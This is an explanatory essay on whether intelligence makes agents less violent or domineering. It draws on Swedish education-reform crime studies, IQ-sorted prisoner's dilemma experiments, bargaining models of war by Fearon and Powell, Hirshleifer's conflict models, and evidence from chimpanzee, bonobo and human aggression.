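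In *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2011) used these differences in timing to study more than 400,000 people. They estimated that an extra year of school reduced a man's chance of a violent conviction by 13% and of a property conviction by 10%. Many boys would have stayed on anyway, so the reform added only 0.28 years to men's schooling on average. By this estimate, the reform cut violent convictions by a little under 4%.

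Other reforms had less consistent effects on violence. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti found an effect of about the same size on violent crime in the United States, while a study of Britain found a clear effect only on property crime. *Education and Criminal Behavior* (Åslund, Grönqvist and colleagues, 2018) examined a later Swedish reform that made vocational courses longer and more academic. Property crime fell, but violent crime did not fall significantly. The effect came mostly in the third year after pupils enrolled, which suggests that being at school gave them less opportunity or inclination to offend.

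Even where longer schooling does reduce violence, intelligence may not be the reason. In *The Effect of Education Policy on Crime* (2012, revised 2025), Ahrsjö, Meghir and colleagues studied fathers who went through Sweden's nine-year school. At enlistment, these men scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests than they would have under the old system, but they also scored 0.17 higher on a psychologist's rating of their ability to cope with military service and war. They later earned more and were more likely to have office jobs, and a man with a good job has more to lose by going to prison.

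The gain in test scores allows a rough check on the comparison of brothers. If the coefficient of −0.10 measured only the effect of intelligence, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would reduce violent convictions by about 5%. That is slightly more than the reform's whole effect, even before counting any effect of income, jobs or self-control. The coefficient therefore probably still overstates the effect of intelligence, but the estimates are too imprecise, and the groups of men too different, to be sure.

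The reform also affected the next generation. Sons of fathers who went through the new schools were 0.8 percentage points less likely to have any conviction by the age of 29, compared with an average of 23.5%. Violent convictions fell by 0.27 points from about 4.5%, though the evidence for this effect is weak. Ahrsjö and colleagues found no statistically reliable rise in the sons' cognitive scores, but they found that the fathers committed fewer crimes and raised their children in neighbourhoods with less youth crime. These seem better explanations for the sons' behaviour than improved reasoning.

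### Angry and planned violence

If intelligence works mainly through foresight and self-control, it should reduce reactive aggression more than instrumental, or planned, aggression. The studies of children's planning ability in the first section had conflicting results, but research on impulsiveness gives the prediction some support. *The longitudinal relationship between executive dysfunction and reactive and proactive aggression* found that impulsiveness in adolescents predicted reactive aggression more strongly than planned aggression. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* summarises earlier work with a similar pattern. Reactive aggression was associated with impaired executive function, the mental skills used to plan and to hold back impulses, while people who used planned aggression had normal executive function.

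Some mental abilities may make planned aggression easier. *Does Affective Theory of Mind Contribute to Proactive Aggression in Boys* studied boys in custody who had serious conduct problems. Those who were better at reading other people's feelings showed more planned aggression but not more reactive aggression, even after the researchers allowed for verbal IQ and psychopathic traits. This makes sense, because an extortionist benefits from knowing what frightens his victim. But boys in custody are an unusual group, and most people who read feelings well don't use that ability to threaten others.

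None of this shows that planned violence attracts intelligent people. Robbery is usually a way to get money, yet men convicted of robbery in Frisell and colleagues' data averaged 3.6 on the test, slightly below the 3.8 of men convicted of assault. However, the most intelligent robbers may have avoided conviction, and some robberies, such as snatching a phone, take little planning.

Among men already in prison for violence, intelligence seems to make little difference to how aggressive they have been. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, tested 269 prisoners aged 18 to 25 in Sweden and rated how often each had fought, assaulted people or otherwise behaved aggressively since adolescence. IQ barely predicted the ratings, with a slight tendency for brighter prisoners to have worse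 histories. This doesn't contradict the national figures, because a sample of prisoners leaves out everyone whose intelligence helped keep them out of prison, either by restraining them or by making it easier to avoid the police.

### Games between players of similar intelligence

Laboratory games remove differences in policing and make it easier to see why people cooperate. But nobody gets hurt in them, and the players have only a few pounds or euros at stake.

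Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran such games with 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, they gave everyone a test of pattern puzzles and then invited higher and lower scorers to separate sessions. Almost nobody guessed how the researchers had formed the groups. Each person played with a series of anonymous partners, and after each round there was usually a three-quarters chance of another round with the same partner.

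In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

The researchers used three other games to find out why. In the stag hunt, two players earn 48 points each if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare earns 25 whatever the other does. In the battle of the sexes, the players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives 48 to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other gives the reverse, so the fair solution is to take turns. In the compromise game, each player can insist or give way. If both give way, they get 48 each. If only one insists, that player gets 52 and the other gets 12. If both insist, they get 10 each.

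| Game | Good arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Gain of 2 points | Higher scorers cooperated far more |
| Compromise game | Both give way | Gain of 4 points | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag | Loss of 23 points | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns | Loss of 25 or 48 points | Higher scorers took turns more often, but both groups kept to turn-taking once they had started |

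The groups differed in how well they kept to an arrangement, but only in games where breaking it brought a small immediate gain and a larger loss later. A player who thinks only about the current round will defect in the prisoner's dilemma to gain 2 extra points, but in the stag hunt that player still has a good reason to keep hunting the stag.

Lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This resembles the letter-reading experiment, where people knew the rule about switching sides but failed to apply it. Their partners retaliated, and small differences grew into large ones. By the last five games, constant defection accounted for an estimated 44% of play in the lower-scoring group and less than 5% in the higher-scoring one. Constant defection was a mistake even in selfish terms, because against the opponents they faced, these players would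 have earned about 28% more by cooperating with those who cooperated.

Intelligence helped people keep up profitable cooperation, but higher scorers did not seem to be kinder. They were no more likely than lower scorers to say they had cooperated because it was right or felt nice, and they punished defection at least as readily. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to one half, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Agreeableness made people more willing to try cooperating. More agreeable players cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before they had any experience of their partners, but most of the advantage disappeared as play went on.

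The same weakness could explain some of the Swedish crime figures. A man who punches someone outside a bar gets satisfaction now and perhaps a prison sentence later, and lower scorers handled this kind of choice badly in the laboratory. But the explanation applies only where violence later has bad consequences for the person who commits it.

Self-interest may not explain everything that intelligent players do. Proto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Stephen Burks and others, in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects selfishness sends nothing. People with higher IQs sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to those who had been generous and less to those who had not. Returning money in a single game is hard to explain as a plan for future profit,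 though it may reflect a habit that is useful in ordinary life.

### When players know who scored higher

Proto and colleagues also ran mixed sessions, in which players of different ability met without knowing one another's scores. Cooperation increased among both higher and lower scorers. Lower scorers did better in these sessions than among themselves, where they cooperated about 14% less and lost about 3.5 points a round. The two groups' earnings converged towards the end, so the higher scorers do not seem to have been exploiting the lower scorers. The higher scorers may instead have taught the others by reliably answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

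A follow-up by the same researchers, *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, again compared sorted groups with mixed ones and found more cooperation in the mixed groups. But brighter players punished weaker partners to correct them only if those partners did not make too many mistakes. Otherwise the brighter players stopped cooperating.

In ordinary life, people usually have some idea of how clever others are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recreated this with 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. Everyone took a test of 36 pattern puzzles. In half of the sessions, players saw their own score and their partner's approximate score during the games, while in the other half they saw no scores. The researchers never called the puzzles an intelligence test.

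In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation. Players with higher scores than their partners became about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round, and the effect grew with the difference in scores. The evidence for lower scorers was mixed, although they too cooperated less when the difference was large. The higher scorers gained nothing measurable from cooperating less, while their partners lost about 2.3 points in the first round of each game. The higher scorers seem to have acted more from distrust than greed, since the share who always defected barely rose. They apparently doubted that a lower-scoring partner would see the value of cooperating.

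The battle of the sexes gave a clearer sign of something like dominance. When the two good outcomes paid 48 and 25, players who knew they had the higher score chose their own preferred option about 6 percentage points more often. Many players had the higher score in some pairs and the lower score in others, and the same person pressed harder against a lower-scoring partner, so the difference was not due to bright people being pushier in general. But the higher-scoring players did not get their preferred outcome any more often. Their partners got theirs less often, and more rounds ended with nothing for either player.

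Lambrecht and colleagues then made the split more unequal, with payoffs of 48 and 12. Brighter players did not press at all for their preferred outcome, even though they now had more to lose by giving way. The weaker players got their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often than in sessions without scores. The researchers suspect that weaker players were less willing to give way for so little, and that brighter players realised this. The payoffs fit that explanation, because a player who refuses to give way to an insistent partner loses 25 points in the milder version but only 12 in the unequal one.

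A group of intelligent people can therefore cooperate well, even though an intelligent person may not cooperate with a less able partner. In the sorted sessions, high scorers mostly met others they could trust to follow a long-term strategy. In the Lambrecht experiment, high scorers could see the benefits of cooperation just as well, but they expected less of their partners and, in one game, expected their partners to give in. Knowing about the difference in ability changed their conduct, since cooperation had not suffered in this way in the anonymous mixed sessions.

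The differences in intelligence between these players were small by any wider standard. Nearly all were university students, and the stronger player in a pair had often solved only a few more puzzles on the test they all took. Both players had the same moves and stood to lose the same amounts. Even a player with a low score could refuse to cooperate and leave his partner with fewer points. In the more unequal game, the prospect of this seems to have been enough to stop the brighter player from pressing for more.

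## Why rational agents can still fight

The students in these experiments could make each other lose a few points, but no player could disarm another or take over the game for good, as governments with armies sometimes can. Better reasoning does not guarantee peace between such governments. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely why even perfectly rational leaders might go to war with each other.

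### The puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon began with the fact that war destroys lives and wealth whoever wins. Both sides could avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand to divide what they are fighting over in a way that reflects their chances of winning. A good explanation of a war therefore has to show why they failed to reach a deal that both preferred, not just that each side expected to gain from fighting.

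Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, and B the rest, is therefore better for both than war. If p is A's chance of winning, this bargaining range runs from p minus A's loss from fighting to p plus B's loss from fighting. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so a range exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

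The calculation assumes that the sides can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling. It also treats each state as a single agent, although a leader may gain from a war while soldiers bear its costs. Fearon thought that such leaders, and irrational ones, matter in practice. He set them aside to see whether war could occur without them, which makes his analysis a good test of the claim that reason leads to peace. He considered three reasons why bargaining might still fail: private information that a side has an incentive to misrepresent, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

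### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A now believes it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. They can't both be right. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division of 1 satisfies both.

Leaders may believe their own patriotic speeches, or two military staffs may study the same facts and reach different forecasts because war is complicated. More intelligence would often help in these cases. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argued that fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate, so any disagreement between them must come from something only one side knows.

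Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better spies, and its leaders knew how far their army had improved. Sharing this knowledge might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but even a more intelligent Japanese government would have had difficulty doing so. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

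A side can also be unsure how much its opponent minds fighting. Suppose both agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether B puts the harm it would suffer from fighting at 0.1 or 0.3 of the territory's value. If A demands 0.7 of the territory, B will give way in either case (assuming it gives way when a deal and a war are worth the same to it). If A demands 0.9, B will give way only if the figure is 0.3. If A thinks there is a 60% chance of that, and war is worth 0.5 to A, then demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, compared with a certain 0.7. A therefore takes a 40% risk of war without making any mistake. B can't remove the risk by saying that fighting would do it little harm, because it would say so either way.

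In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster and discounted the warnings. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, partly because it makes war more likely, a risk that a bluffer might be afraid to take. More intelligent governments would probably read such signals better, though they might also bluff better.

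Better reasoning could still make war less likely by reducing misjudgement, which Fearon suggested may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main problem, leaders would take an opponent's stubbornness as evidence that he was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

But better knowledge doesn't always prevent war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell pointed out that in the usual models, which explain war by secrets and bluffs, a state that knows exactly what its opponent will accept always prefers to concede it. Britain in the 1930s doesn't fit these models. The government offered Hitler concessions while it was unsure of his aims. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, it grew more confident that it understood him and decided it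 would rather fight than satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by secrets, because after a few years each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

Governments nearly always have secrets, but most disputes end without war. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore treats Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

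### Indivisible stakes

Rational agents may fight over something they can't divide, such as the Spanish throne. A dispute over it helped bring France and Prussia to war in 1870. Fearon doubted that such cases often explain war by themselves. The sides can usually pay compensation, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Intelligence might help them think of these arrangements, but people may reject even a clever one, just as few Spaniards would have accepted a new king every three years.

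Powell showed that drawing lots can fail because the loser has a reason to fight. If a lottery gives A the throne with probability 0.6, it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both prefer this to war, from which A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.3. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while it can still expect 0.3 from war. Unless somebody can make B accept the result, B will fight, and A will expect this before the draw. Powell concluded that an indivisible prize leads to war only because the sides can't bind themselves to a peaceful way of awarding it.

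### When one side is getting stronger

Commitment problems are the hardest for intelligence to solve. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would settle who gets both prizes, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting it. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war now, but next year its chance will be 0.9.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting over the second prize, so it won't accept less, which leaves B at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B.

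| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| The best peace for B that A would keep | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A peace both would prefer to war now | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

B fights even though peace is worth more in total. A would promise the deal in the last row, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it expects from war. But the deal requires A to accept 0.6 next year, when it could get 0.8 by fighting, so both sides know A would break its promise.

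Neither side has misunderstood anything, and neither has to be unusually greedy. As Fearon stressed, the declining side attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if its rival would never attack. B attacks partly because it looks ahead. If it thought only about this year, it would accept an offer of the whole prize rather than fight a war worth 0.6.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, concern for the future helped players cooperate. But those players always kept the power to retaliate, whereas B is about to lose most of its power. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of such models by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), likewise explains that people who care more about the future may be more willing to fight if victory brings a lasting advantage that a series of short-term settlements would not.

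Powell found a general condition behind wars of this kind. What the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the total both sides save by not fighting. In the example, A can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 by fighting later, a rise of 0.3. Peace saves only 0.2, so B attacks. If A's later chance of winning were 0.8 or less, or if peace saved each side 0.15 or more, A could offer B a peace at least as good as war and still have reason to keep to it. Large, rapid shifts in power are dangerous because they leave less room for a deal than slow ones do.

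Surprise attacks can meet the same condition. Suppose A would win a war over a single prize with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did, and fighting would lose each side a tenth of the prize's value. Then A expects 0.65 from striking first and B expects 0.45. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize can give both sides as much as they expect from striking first. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell counts as a shift in power. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which peace is the only outcome when defenders have an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome when attackers do. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

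Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. Powell explains that a chain of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the military balance only slightly. The danger comes from giving up something like a mountain pass, which can change the balance a lot at once.

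Even a stable balance can be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the endless cost might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, since a state may attack in the hope of winning and no longer having to pay for deterrence.

The historical evidence for these models is suggestive but not decisive. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have bound itself to restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself. The two-year example also assumes, without explaining why, that a war settles both years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing accounts of commitment problems fail to explain how fighting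 brings a lasting settlement.

### Producing and seizing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied agents who have no binding agreements at all and must divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. His models use a contest success function, a formula that turns fighting effort into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. If A puts in effort a and B puts in effort b, the most common version is

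A's chance = a^m / (a^m + b^m).

The number m measures how decisive greater effort is. If A makes twice B's effort, A's odds of winning are 2 to 1 when m is 1 and 8 to 1 when m is 3.

Hirshleifer (1991) found in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose A has 120 units of resources and B has 60, and they fight over everything the two of them produce. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the model, with m equal to 1, each side does best to put 45 units into fighting, which is three quarters of B's resources but only three eighths of A's. Together they produce 90 units and each expects to get 45, although A began with twice as much as B. Both would have been better off at peace, keeping what they could each produce.

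The equality ends when the poorer side has too few resources to match what the richer side puts into fighting. With m equal to 1, this happens once B has less than a third of A's resources. If A has 160 and B has 20, B puts everything into fighting and A puts in 40. A then expects 80 and B expects 40, so B still does far better than its resources would suggest. The paradox disappears when fighting is decisive enough. If m is 3, A again puts in 40 but expects eight times as much as B, the same as its original advantage in resources. If m is 4, A expects about twelve times as much as B.

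The models also show how intelligence could leave an agent more peaceful and worse off than its rival. Suppose A and B have equal resources, but A's intelligence makes it four times as good at producing and no better at fighting. A gives up more output than B for every hour it spends on weapons, so it arms less. With m equal to 1, A puts half as much into fighting as B and wins a third of the time. If intelligence improved A's fighting as much as its production, the effect would be the same as giving A more resources.

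Whether the two sides can live unarmed depends partly on how their efforts determine the outcome of a fight. Under the formula above, if neither side has weapons, the first to make even a few can take everything. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this with a formula based on the difference between the two efforts, in which an unarmed side keeps some share. Hirshleifer thought the second formula suited conflicts where defenders have refuges and attackers grow tired. Under it, two unarmed sides may have no reason to start arming. The same agents could therefore live in peace in the mountains but arm against each other on an open plain, without any change in their intelligence.

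### More intelligence on one side or both

Better reasoning should prevent some wars that begin with a bad forecast, and it may help people find compromises they had missed. It doesn't by itself reveal an opponent's secrets or make a promise binding. When only one side becomes more intelligent, that may even cause a war. If better planning and weapons design would raise A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9, B has the same reason to attack now as if A were recruiting more soldiers, because B expects that A will be able to demand more later. This is true even if B doesn't think A is malicious. People bargaining with AI systems could face a similar problem.

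The best reply is that more intelligent agents might also find better ways to verify and commit. In the two-year example, A would benefit from limiting its own future strength. If it could keep its later chance of winning just below 0.8, B would accept peace, and A would get about 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. Fearon notes that European states in the classical balance of power sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains when they gained territory themselves. Intelligent agents could also design better inspections, or break a dangerous concession into small steps that each side can check.

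This reply is persuasive, because both sides lose something if they fail to find such an arrangement, so both have a reason to look for one. But A has to limit its strength in a way that B can see and A can't quickly undo. That may be possible with fortresses or missiles, but it is much harder with knowledge, since engineers can't forget how to build a weapon. And if inspectors get better at detecting violations, cheats may also get better at hiding them. Powell compares a peaceful settlement to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial as long as the loser can't ignore the result. Within a country, courts and police can usually make the loser comply. Rival states would have to create something that could force them to comply, and then trust whoever controlled it.

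## Whether intelligence goes with dominance among primates and people

Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, and they have no courts or police to enforce a settlement. If intelligence alone made a species gentle, chimpanzees should be gentler than most animals.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (2014), Wilson, Boesch and colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities that researchers had watched for a combined 426 years. They counted 152 killings: 58 observers saw, 41 they inferred from evidence such as bite wounds, and 53 they only suspected. Excluding the suspected cases, communities averaged about one killing every four years. Males made up 92% of the attackers. Most victims belonged to another community, and in attacks between communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight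 to one.

Wilson and colleagues found that killings among the apes rose with the number of adult males and with population density. They found no support for some anthropologists' view that people had caused the violence by feeding the apes or clearing their forests. The rate of killing was highest at Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site in Uganda.

The Ngogo community of about 200 chimpanzees later split in two. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) records 24 attacks over the seven years from 2018, in which one group killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants from the other. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 males disappeared, and that chimpanzee communities split like this only about once in 500 years. The victims were former companions, so fear of strangers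 can't explain the attacks.

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in 92 years of observing four bonobo communities. At the chimpanzee rate, there would have been about 21 confirmed killings. In August 2024 a bonobo infant died a day after members of another community attacked her mother and carried the infant off. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, call this the first documented death of its kind but doubt it was infanticide. The female who ended up with the infant seems to have tried to nurse her.

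Bonobos are also aggressive, though. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) followed 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania. Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, so which species looks more violent depends on what one counts.

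| Measure | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Killings observed or inferred | 99 in 426 years | 0 in 92 years |
| Aggressive acts involving a followed male, per hour (median) | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Share of the males' own attacks made with male allies | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| Attacks by females on followed males | 12 in 7,309 hours | 82 in 2,047 hours |

Male bonobos also have steeper hierarchies among themselves than male chimpanzees do, although females commonly outrank them.

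Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male bonobos fight more often because fighting is safer for them. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may have to face his opponent's allies as well. The biologists' Hawk-Dove game shows how this could work. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. Hawks always fight, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. If a share h of the population are hawks, then on average

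a hawk gets h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V, and a dove gets (1 − h)V/2.

Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks, h, equals V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. If C is greater than V, the population settles at that share. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury does 4 units of harm, half the animals are hawks. If an injury does 10 units of harm, only a fifth are. Fights can therefore become rarer when they become more dangerous, even if no animal becomes kinder or cleverer.

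The results also vary from group to group. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 22 groups in European zoos and found no overall difference in aggression between chimpanzees and bonobos. The three most aggressive groups included two of bonobos and one of chimpanzees, as did the three least aggressive. But zoo apes have no neighbours to raid, so the study leaves out the kind of violence in which the species differ most. Brian Hare, who has argued that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, made a similar point about wild apes when he told The New York Times (2024) that chimpanzees murder and bonobos don't.

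Intelligence is a poor explanation for that difference. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave both species a wide range of tests in 2010, chimpanzees did better with tools and bonobos did better on social problems, but neither was clearly ahead overall. Killing rates also vary widely among chimpanzees. Eastern chimpanzees killed far more often than bonobos, but Wilson and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the western chimpanzees' rate from the bonobos'. Crowding explains only part of this variation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings at Taï in Ivory Coast stayed rare even when the population was larger. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that a community in Gabon with only seven or eight adult males killed 0.8 outsiders a year, one of the highest rates on record.

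### Elephants and orangutans

Elephants and orangutans are also clever. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, cites them as evidence that dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

*Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) reports only 75 dominance interactions among females in Sri Lanka over six years, and these revealed no clear ranking. Female African savannah elephants in Kenya had 264 such interactions in fewer hours of observation, and older females clearly outranked younger ones. A plausible explanation is that the Sri Lankan park gets about four times as much rain, so food is easier to find and elephants can more easily avoid a rival by walking away. But this rests on one population of each species.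 An outside researcher told Mongabay, in *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016), that elephants might settle their rank through scents or low-pitched sounds that people can't detect.

Evidence from male elephants does support the point about testosterone. Bulls periodically enter musth, a state in which their testosterone, aggression and rank all rise. *Patterns and determinants of elephant attacks on humans in Nepal* counted 412 attacks between 2000 and mid-2020, 274 of them fatal. Lone bulls or groups of young males made 85% of the attacks, and about half involved a bull in musth. But testosterone doesn't determine which sex is in charge. *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* found that chimpanzees and bonobos have the same pattern of sex differences in these hormones, although female bonobos often outrank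 males and female chimpanzees rarely do.

Orangutans have little hierarchy, mainly because they live largely alone, but their encounters can still be brutal. Kralick (2026), in *No More Sneaking Around*, cites a 1985 study by John Mitani in which males used force in 157 of 179 matings. She warns that the use of force varies with circumstances, and that both large and small males use it. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* reports that at one site in Borneo, 81% of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans.

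### Why so few species cannot settle the matter

Even if intelligence has no effect on violence, the more intelligent of two species will be the more violent one about half the time. Adding the other great apes helps less than it seems to, because they inherited many traits from shared ancestors and so are not independent tests. Researchers also have no agreed way to rank an elephant's intelligence against an ape's.

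José María Gómez and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2016, using causes of death in 1,024 species of mammals. They estimated that members of the same species cause about 0.3% of deaths among mammals generally but about 2% among primates, and that early humans were close to the primate rate. Meerkats had the highest rate, killing each other in almost a fifth of recorded deaths. Killing was more common in social and territorial species. These figures count slightly against the idea that clever animals are gentler, but the records are patchy, and primates differ from other mammals in many ways besides intelligence.

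### Did intelligence evolve for scheming?

In the 1960s and 1970s Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey suggested that primates became clever largely because they had to deal with one another. A rival is harder to predict than a fruit tree because he can change his plans. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). One of their examples was a young baboon who came upon an adult female digging up a root. He was in no danger, but he screamed as though she had attacked him. His mother ran up and chased the female away, and he ate the root.

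Byrne and Nadia Corp later found that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, deceived one another more often. Robin Dunbar had already found that these primates tend to live in larger groups. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they must remember where fruit ripens, or because fruit supplies more energy for a large brain. The dispute remains open, and supporters of the social hypothesis can reply that group size is a crude measure of how complicated relationships are.

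Even if the social hypothesis is right, it doesn't mean that intelligence serves only domination, because keeping an ally requires much the same understanding of others as planning a coup. Frans de Waal described both behaviours in a colony of chimpanzees at Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands. The apes groomed each other and reconciled after fights, but males also formed alliances to take power. After a male called Luit deposed the old leader, Yeroen, Yeroen helped a younger male, Nikkie, take Luit's place and gained access to females in return. In 1980, after Luit had regained the top position, Yeroen and Nikkie attacked him one night, and he died of his wounds.

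### Executing the bully

Humans are better than chimpanzees at both holding back from violence and organising it. Strangers on a crowded train usually put up with jostling that might start a fight among chimpanzees, yet people also wage wars. This fits the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's view that our ancestors became less prone to outbursts but remained good at planned attacks.

In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) argues that our species has gone through about 300,000 years of unusually strong selection against hot-tempered violence, much as farmers breed tamer animals. He reviews nine explanations, each of which has to account for why highly aggressive men left fewer descendants and why this happened only in our species. He favours the explanation that language allowed weaker men to plan together to kill a bully.

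A chimpanzee who attacks a stronger male risks having nobody join in. This is the stag hunt again, except that whoever acts alone may die. People can talk to find out who else would join, agree on a time and attack while the bully is asleep, when his strength hardly matters.

Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, used similar evidence to explain political equality. In a 1993 survey of 48 small societies, most of them without strong leaders, he found that people still had the desire to dominate but joined together to stop anyone from doing it. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". They usually began with mockery or disobedience. If that failed, they might desert the offender or drive him out, and in extreme cases they killed him. Richard Lee recorded such a case among the !Kung of the Kalahari, where a man named /Twi had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight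 and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility.

Wrangham is mainly explaining an inherited temperament, and Boehm a political arrangement that every generation has to maintain. The two accounts are compatible, but Boehm's could be true even if human genes had not changed. In both accounts, language and planning help keep the peace by making force more effective. Men who can kill a tyrant can also kill a heretic or a woman who disobeys them, and Wrangham thinks they often did. The change also did not end killing between groups. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports that hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees kill members of other groups at similar rates.

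A rough calculation suggests that even rare executions could have changed human nature. If each generation killed the most aggressive 1% of men before they had children, the average aggressiveness of the remaining men would be 0.027 standard deviations lower. If 30% of the variation is heritable, and only fathers are affected, the next generation would be about 0.004 standard deviations lower. At that rate, aggressiveness would fall by a full standard deviation in about 250 generations, or some 6,000 years. It is less clear that bullies were killed before they had children. A man who had already fathered a large family by intimidating his rivals might leave more descendants than his executioners.

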